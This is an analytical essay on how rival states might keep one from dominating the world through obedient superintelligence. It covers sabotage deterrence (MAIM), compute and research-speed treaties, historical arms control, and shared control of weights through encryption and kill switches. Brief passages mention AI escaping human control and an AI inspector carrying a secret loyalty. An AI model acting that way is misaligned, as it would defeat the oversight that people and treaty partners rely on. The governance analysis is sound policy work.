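In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe.

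America's monopoly on atomic bombs did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while that monopoly still held. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it kept the city supplied by flying in food and coal.

The United States also held back when it was much stronger, so weakness alone doesn't explain its restraint. By 1953, it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had little more than 100. President Dwight Eisenhower privately wondered whether waiting would make a later war worse, but his administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated against American allies, so it is hard to say how much of this restraint was moral and how much came from fear.

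The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. A country with a lead in AI could also overestimate how long its lead would last.

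These years are good evidence that a leader will not necessarily attack to preserve its monopoly. They are much weaker evidence about what the state that is behind would do, because the Soviet Union had no realistic way to stop American bomb production in the late 1940s. Belmark, by contrast, could hack Ardia's data centres or fire missiles at them, and its own nuclear weapons might discourage Ardia from retaliating.

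A monopoly on superintelligence might be far more useful than a monopoly on early atomic bombs. Superintelligence might design better weapons and build the factories to make them, so a four-year monopoly like America's could be enough to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. American leaders in the 1940s were also restrained by the need for soldiers to occupy any territory they conquered, because most of their army had gone home. Obedient machines could weaken that restraint by taking the soldiers' place.

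### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state may be able to stop a rival's AI programme without starting a full war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents from nuclear programmes, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Israeli airstrikes also destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the United States or China would attack the other.

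Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent any state from dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If Ardia made a bid for dominance, Belmark would disrupt its AI project, perhaps starting with a cyberattack and eventually bombing data centres. Ardia would not make the bid because it would expect this response.

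The proposal responds to a gap in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers can retaliate, but the loser of an AGI race may have no way to punish the winner afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this difference. Its model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, however, so it applies less well to a world in which the loser still has working nuclear missiles.

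MAIM would have to work before the race was over. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%.
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
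3. If both are true, the United States will back down and not risk a world war. He gives this about 60% too.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China will attack and the United States won't back down. That wouldn't always mean war, since the United States might move its AI projects underground, but it is a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace.

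The first claim is doubtful if Chinese leaders trust their nuclear weapons or expect to catch up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might stay competitive by stealing American models. It could then avoid domination without attacking anything.

The second claim requires China to decide when to act. AI improves gradually, without the unmistakable signal of a nuclear strike. Ardia could add a few more chips each month and never give Belmark an obvious moment to respond. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty probably makes it more careful. Belmark could also begin with minor sabotage to show Ardia what it would not tolerate.

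Belmark would still have to know what Ardia was doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A country can retaliate after an attack that everyone has seen, but it must sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeds. Belmark might act too late if its spies missed an important discovery, or attack for no reason if they mistook an ordinary system for a dangerous one.

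As for the third claim, a democracy might well prefer negotiation to a nuclear crisis, especially if most voters had never wanted to dominate China. But its leaders might refuse to give in to an attack on American soil. Solving alignment could make backing down harder. Once AI was known to be obedient, an American president could no longer say that the country was slowing down for its own safety, and the decision would look like surrender.

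Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable and predictable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but a weaker reason to depend on it. Preparation could include keeping data centres away from cities and military bases so that an attack would kill fewer people.

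Some ways of making MAIM more stable would create other risks. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals could watch the companies' projects and sabotage them without using missiles. But weaker security would help criminals and other governments steal the models.

The threat of sabotage under MAIM might work best as a reason to negotiate. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have little reason to stop. Each country would also need to check that the other had slowed down, or both would soon be tempted to restart in secret.

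## Binding limits: what they would restrict and who would accept them

Suppose Ardia and Belmark negotiate a treaty against domination. It could be looser than most draft treaties on advanced AI, which are meant to stop AI escaping human control and so would keep everyone from building superintelligence. It could even allow superintelligence, as long as Belmark could still refuse Ardia's demands afterwards. The two states might limit computing power, automated AI research, automated armies, or the weapons and sensors that threaten a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some of these limits would be much easier to check than others, and some would deprive the world of far more benefits.

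### Computing power

The most detailed plan for limiting computing power comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Inspectors would count the calculations used to train each AI model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train.

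The rules would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit, while a data centre with 100,000 would need less than three hours. Inspectors could therefore ignore most small users.

Chips are easier to track than software because few companies make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and finding existing ones through supply records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips to check whether they were training new models or only running old ones.

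A limit on training alone would do too little to prevent domination, because Ardia could still run as many copies of its existing AI as its chips allowed. With nine times Belmark's computing power, it could run about nine times as many AI hackers or weapons designers. A treaty to prevent domination would probably have to limit total computing power as well, or at least the amount that armed forces could use.

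Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a training run at the limit in five years would match one that uses 32 times the limit today. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research as well, and lets the parties change the thresholds.

Under binding limits, people could keep using existing AI but might wait decades for anything much better. That wait is reasonable if it avoids extinction. It is harder to justify if AI is obedient and the only danger is who controls it, because a superintelligence might cure many diseases in that time.

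### Automated AI research

A short lead is dangerous mainly because AI can speed up AI research, so a treaty could slow that process directly. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

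A wait that applied to both states could shrink Ardia's advantage without taking away its lead. Suppose each AI needs 30 days to build a successor twice as capable, and Belmark is always 90 days behind:

| | No wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | 30 days | 105 days |
| Improvement in a year | about 4,000-fold | about 11-fold |
| Ardia's AI compared with Belmark's | 8 times as capable | 1.8 times as capable |

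Progress would still be very fast, so the world would lose much less than under a ban on training. Belmark would also have more time to copy Ardia's advances or prepare defences.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors would have to know when a company finished a model, when it first used that model for research, and how much computing power the research took. Satellites cannot detect any of this. An AI can also switch from fixing a bank's software to improving its own training methods on the same chips.

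Amodei thinks outside evaluators with the same access as employees are the key to verifying such commitments, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But evaluators inside private American companies would not reassure China about a secret government laboratory, and China would have to admit inspectors to its own laboratories. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants government and industry to form a consortium to build prototypes of verification technology, which suggests the tools are not ready.

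Solving alignment could make inspection easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements. An obedient AI inspector could read a laboratory's private records, report only whether the laboratory had broken the rules, and then delete everything it had read. Both states would first have to be satisfied that nobody had given the inspector a secret loyalty.

### Automated armies

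A treaty could limit the forces that AI controls instead of AI development. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and inspectors visited bases to count them. Inspectors could count large armed robots, warships and aircraft in much the same way.

Small drones would be hard to count because civilian factories can build them quickly. Limits on autonomy would be even harder to verify, since a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one overnight. A treaty might therefore set a minimum number of human operators for each unit. Inspectors could check the number by watching exercises, but an army could ignore the minimum once a war began.

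Civilians would lose little from such limits, but some soldiers would die doing jobs that robots could have done. A small country defending itself against a larger one might need the robots most. The limits would also leave Ardia free to hack its rivals or outgrow them.

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the parties left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

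Most states wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But all 128 parties have to agree, so any of them can block one. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, blames mainly Russia for what it calls a collapse. The states that wanted a mandate to negotiate binding law failed to get one, although drafting will go ahead.

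Even a binding rule might do little to protect the balance of power. Much of the campaign for such a rule aims to keep a person responsible for each decision to kill. If a single loyal officer could approve 1,000 attacks an hour, Ardia could follow that rule and still conquer its neighbours with very few people.

### Threats to nuclear retaliation

The narrowest treaty would protect Belmark's ability to retaliate. It could limit interceptors in space, underwater sensor networks that track submarines, and weapons that destroy warning satellites. Other countries can see rocket launches and large tests, so they could check some of these limits from a distance. Civilians would lose little, but Ardia would have to accept a weaker defence against a minor nuclear power or an accidental launch.

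Cyberattacks would be the biggest gap in these limits. Ardia could promise not to break into Belmark's nuclear command system, but Belmark couldn't count hidden software the way it counts interceptors, so it would still have to rely mostly on its own security.

The United States and China already have a modest understanding about AI and nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a person, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. This might prevent an accidental war, but it doesn't stop either country from using AI to find and destroy the other's missiles. An agreement of this kind also wouldn't directly protect the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

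### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves vulnerable to missiles because they saw dangers in missile defences even if the defences stayed under human control. A country with good defences might strike first and survive the retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

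The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

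Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. The rule about radars was especially useful because radars took years to build and were impossible to hide. In 1983, American intelligence found a large one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government eventually admitted that this broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle the radar. The violation was serious, but the radar took too long to build to give the Soviet Union a sudden advantage.

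Defences stayed small under the treaty, though both countries went on adding nuclear warheads for years. It is hard to know how much difference the treaty made, because the defences of the time were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and the American programme had survived a Senate challenge in 1969 by a single vote. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it, even though the treaty allowed it to keep the site open.

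In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying the United States needed protection from terrorists and rogue states. The treaty ended in June 2002. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Weeks earlier, however, it had signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce warheads. The withdrawal didn't cause an immediate crisis, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

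This history shows that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable to each other and keep the agreement for 30 years. But the United States gave up a defence that barely worked, and withdrew from the agreement when it expected to build a better one. Superintelligence might work extremely well, so giving it up would be a much greater sacrifice.

Leaving an AI treaty could also have faster effects than leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. The United States put its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, two years after that treaty ended, and its defence against long-range missiles is still small. If Ardia left an AI treaty that had only required it to stop training, it could restart the same day on chips it already owned. The AI treaty would have to create a delay, perhaps by keeping large numbers of chips in places where other countries could disable them.

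### Which proposals would survive solved alignment

The supporters of current proposals give several reasons for them, and solved alignment would remove only some:

| Proposal | Reasons that would disappear | Reasons that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Misaligned AI might take over or cause human extinction | AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power or help terrorists |
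| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Researchers need time to align superintelligence | A few people might gain too much power, or make changes nobody could reverse |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | AI that builds its own successors might escape control | People might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons |

Scher and colleagues say that misalignment is their main reason for a halt, but that people who don't worry about it might support one too. They want the halt to last until researchers have solved critical alignment problems. If that were the only condition for ending it, the treaty would lapse just as states gained the ability to build obedient superintelligence. A treaty meant to prevent one state from dominating others would need another condition, such as an agreement on who would control the first system.

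The MIRI draft's executive council would at first include only the United States and China, though it could later admit other countries. This would make decisions easier, but a country that fears domination by those two would have little reason to feel safe.

*Plan A* comes closer to a balance-of-power agreement. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the countries use the time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep their choices reversible.

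Those last two aims would still make sense if AI were obedient, and so would what *A short summary of AI 2040* calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". As the name suggests, each side could destroy the other's computers if the deal broke down. This would provide the delay that a simple ban on training lacks.

In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If such growth is possible under a treaty, the lost benefits would be modest. But a government that needed so few workers would be free of one of the main restraints on its power years before superintelligence arrived.

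*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all the computing power but has no real procedures for making decisions. This objection is stronger if alignment is solved. While nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, the parties can at least agree to wait, but once they know how, they have to decide who may build it and what it may do.

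Amodei proposes American legislation, not a treaty. Besides speed limits, he wants risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and measures to control the overall pace of progress. VandeHei and Allen report that he also suggests the government should be able to block a model's training or release. Such a law could make accidents and misuse less likely. But it would not limit the American government, and would give it more control over the most powerful AI, which China could reasonably see as a danger.

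*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had little support outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. This is a fair concern about a law that covers every AI developer, but it matters less for the balance of power, because a start-up couldn't achieve world domination with a small model, and a treaty could exempt such companies.

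OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, for a different reason. It warns that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Strictly assuming that alignment is solved rules this out. In practice, a president who can't understand an obedient system's advice might follow it blindly, so some of the concern would remain. But limiting AI's capability relative to people would not keep countries level with one another.

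### Why a leader might refuse

A treaty against domination would require the largest concessions from the state most likely to dominate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats access to chips as the main way to preserve the democratic lead that Amodei wants. People who share this aim will not want to give up the lead for a treaty, especially if they no longer fear losing control of AI.

China has the opposite worry. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) recounts its author telling a counterpart in Beijing about American and Soviet nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little, but it shows how a weaker party might believe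 that arms control would only delay its defeat.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *Plan A* avoids this conflict by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Washington might reject a deal with those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's advantage as containment. He is right that verification can't settle which country should be ahead.

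States have sometimes agreed to binding limits for a while. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States gave up a building programme that might have made its navy the world's strongest, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for it. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, but many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

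An AI treaty could let a weaker state narrow the gap without requiring the leader to give up any chips. Suppose Ardia has 75 units of computing power and Belmark has 15. Freezing both would keep the ratio at five to one, and cutting both to 15 would cost Ardia four-fifths of its chips. If the treaty instead let each add 15 units a year, Ardia would have 135 after four years and Belmark 75, a ratio of 1.8 to one. Ardia would still be ahead, but it would have to let Belmark buy or make the extra chips.

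### How cheating could pay

Aschenbrenner's objection that one secret project could win the race is strongest against strict limits. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could exceed MIRI's upper limit in little more than a day. In a year, it could train a model with about 300 times the computing power anyone else could legally use. If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, the same data centre would need about three years to match a legal model. A looser limit would prevent less progress, but it would also make a small violation less valuable, so it may be better when the aim is to stop one state from pulling ahead.

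The speed of progress also affects the chance of catching a cheat in time. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, they have about a 72% chance of finding it within a year, but only 27% within three months. Speed limits would therefore make inspections more useful, although the people running a secret project wouldn't obey them.

States have cheated on a large scale before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the same year as the missile treaty, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspections, and laboratories were much easier to hide than radars. Research into better algorithms is likewise easier to hide than large data centres.

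### What might persuade the leader

States might accept limits more readily before they know who will win. The United States leads in models and chips, while China installs far more industrial robots, so each has some reason to fear losing. They could sign a treaty now that would take effect only when AI reached an agreed level, such as doing most AI research without human help. But the American lead in computing power is already large, and a government confident of winning won't put much value on protection against losing.

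Chip suppliers could make the leader less confident by refusing to sell to any country that rejected limits. But the main suppliers depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to try this against the United States.

The United States has used chips to pressure China instead. Goldstein and Salib want it to use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. This leverage has limits. The Washington Times reports that, months after the United States allowed H200 sales to China, the commerce secretary testified that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. A country trying to make its own chips may not give up much for access to someone else's.

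Slowing American companies might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. The United States could therefore limit its own companies first without losing its whole lead, and offer to extend the limits if China accepted inspections. This would work only to the extent that China's progress depends on America's.

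If AI is obedient, fear of war might be a leader's strongest reason to sign an agreement on limits. Belmark might sabotage Ardia's data centres or attack before Belmark becomes helpless, and Ardia could avoid this by accepting limits that leave Belmark able to defend itself. Ardia has to believe the threat while Belmark can still hurt it. If Ardia's leaders expect to be safe from retaliation within a year, they may stall the negotiations until then, so Belmark would need at least temporary limits before the talks began.

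## Shared access: joint projects, shared benefits and promises not to dominate

A state that refuses to give up superintelligence might still agree to share it. Ardia could share the income from its AI, the use of it, or control over it.

Suppose Ardia pays Belmark a fifth of what its superintelligence earns. Belmark's people would be rich, but the income would affect the balance of power only through what Belmark bought with it. Its government could spend some of the money on defence. However, the weapons it could buy would be worse than those Ardia's AI designed, and Ardia could stop paying at any time.

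Letting Belmark use the AI changes the balance directly, because Belmark could have the same system find weaknesses in Belmark's networks or design quieter submarines. But if Belmark only rents access over the internet, Ardia can read its requests and cut it off just before a war. If Belmark has its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it, Ardia can't take the system back, though it might build a better one.

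Control means having a say in what the system may do, who may use it and whether to build a successor. A veto over military uses would let Belmark block the system's use in an attack, even if Belmark had no copy of it. A vote would give Belmark far less control if Ardia could always outvote it.

### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think both should prefer this arrangement because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having everything.

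A simple formula, added here for illustration, shows how a deal to share benefits could work. Suppose a share *s* of the world's resources is worth √*s* to a government, so that each extra bit matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of getting everything, and otherwise nothing, is worth only 0.2. A government with a chance *p* of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

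If Ardia has an 80% chance of winning, it should accept anything above 64%, and Belmark should accept anything above 4%. Those minimums add up to 68%, so they can bargain over the other 32%. The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer:

| Ardia's chance of winning | Least Ardia would accept | Least Belmark would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
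| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once Ardia is certain to win, anything it gives Belmark is charity.

The result depends on governments' attitudes to risk. Economists measure risk aversion with an index, which is 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index above 1, and that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4, so there may be more room for a deal than the table suggests. But those figures describe attitudes to money. If Ardia's leaders valued 80% of the world exactly as much as an 80% chance of all of it, and Belmark's leaders were equally indifferent to risk, neither side would gain from a deal. Leaders who wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

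Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If Ardia thinks it has a 90% chance and Belmark thinks its own chance is 50%, Ardia will demand at least 81% and Belmark at least 25%, a total of 106%.

Power is also harder to divide than wealth. If Ardia had 64% of the world's military strength, it might use that strength to take the other 36%. A workable bargain would probably have to divide the income and leave Belmark able to defend itself.

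### What could make the winner keep its promise

A promise to share faces the commitment problem, because the winner could break it and nobody could punish the winner for doing so. The bargain therefore has to set limits, before anyone wins, on what the winner can do alone.

Several states could jointly control the model's weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by MacAskill, proposes encrypting the weights so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founding members agree. Shamir's secret sharing is one way to do this. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph, and each member knows a different point on the line. One member alone can't work out anything about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the edge at any height, but any two members can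 draw the line and read off the key. With a more complicated curve, the scheme can require six members out of nine.

Encrypted weights have to be decrypted to run the system, and whoever controls the chips at that moment might copy them. States could therefore share control of the data centres as well. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a kill switch that no country could use by itself. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by not sending theirs. The chips themselves would have to enforce this, because otherwise the host country could disconnect the switch.

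*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a copy of MacAskill's note with fuller footnotes, concedes that the United States might well refuse to let foreigners switch off its data centres. It mentions a milder arrangement in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips, the other members could destroy the rest, but if better software doubled what each chip could do every three months, the United States would make up the loss in three months. The other members would do better to keep their chips and run their own copy of the system. Together they would then roughly match the United States, preserving a balance of power inside the project.

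If alignment is solved, developers could also build the promise into the AI, so that Ardia's system would refuse to attack Belmark without the approval of several governments. Belmark's inspectors would examine how Ardia trained the system, test it, and record a digital fingerprint of its weights. They could then check that every copy in use had the same fingerprint, so that Ardia couldn't quietly retrain it. They would still have to make sure that the system had no secret loyalty and that Ardia wasn't running a second system in a data centre they didn't know about. Ruling out a second system would require the same close accounting of chips as a treaty that limits computing power.

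States could also stay dependent on one another for chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. In a slow transition, this would give Ardia a reason to behave well. But in an intelligence explosion driven by software, cutting off its supply of new chips would take effect too slowly to matter much, so shared control of the chips it already has would protect other states better.

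### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to share control of atomic energy in 1946, while it was the only country with the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and experts, had proposed the basic idea that March. An international authority would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants too. The report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

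Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much stricter. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no great power able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow.

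The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who should give something up first. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after a further stage of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious negotiations. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side changed its position in six months, and that the Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December.

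Each government had good reason for its position. If the Soviet Union accepted inspections and the deal then collapsed, America would still have bombs and the knowledge to build more, while the Soviet Union would have neither. If America destroyed its bombs first, it would have to trust a closed dictatorship not to build any in secret.

Better terms might not have secured an agreement. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical plans for international control can attract broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". A government can gain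 by praising a plan it expects its rival to reject.

The Soviet bomb of 1949 ended any realistic chance of a central authority. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* notes that the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952 and that a much weaker agency followed in 1957.

An AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. If Belmark had to stop training advanced AI before Ardia gave up sole control of its own, Belmark would be in the same position as the Soviet Union. The two states could instead take small steps at the same time. For each tenth of its data centres that Belmark opened to inspectors, Ardia might place a tenth of its own under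 joint control.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar explain that the United States could have built a network by itself but chose a joint project, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough.

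The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law behind the satellite project. Members invested money and received a financial return, satellite service and free access to the technology. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. The rules capped new members' combined share at 17% and guaranteed that the United States would never have less than 50.5%.

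America could not decide everything alone, however. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock over certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra votes required fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

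The United States also promised to negotiate permanent terms later, and it did. The new agreements took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40%, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. The American company COMSAT gave up its role as manager. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later accept a smaller role. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because satellites could never have let the United States dominate its partners. The American lead was also expected to shrink, so partners could have left if the United States broke its promises. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to share control in this way if it expects AI to make it more dominant over time.

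### A joint project to build AGI

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its approval. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

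Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need support from at least five of its eight founding partners. MacAskill thinks the United States would reject a plan that gave it less power, and that influence over a few crucial decisions would give the other members most of the benefit.

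The draft treaty at the end of his note protects them less well because it omits the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, which is just over two-thirds, and could make every decision alone.

Even under the stricter rule, enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any measure against itself. Its partners would therefore depend mainly on the encrypted weights and the kill switches for protection. If the United States refused those, as MacAskill thinks it might, the project would give it foreign money and talent while leaving it almost as free to act as before.

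The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AI's help. But waiting undermines the bargain, which depends on states not yet knowing who will win. If America gained a decisive advantage over its partners within a year of AGI, it could dictate the permanent terms. The founding treaty should therefore include a few protections that no later negotiation can remove, including each member's control of its share of the weights.

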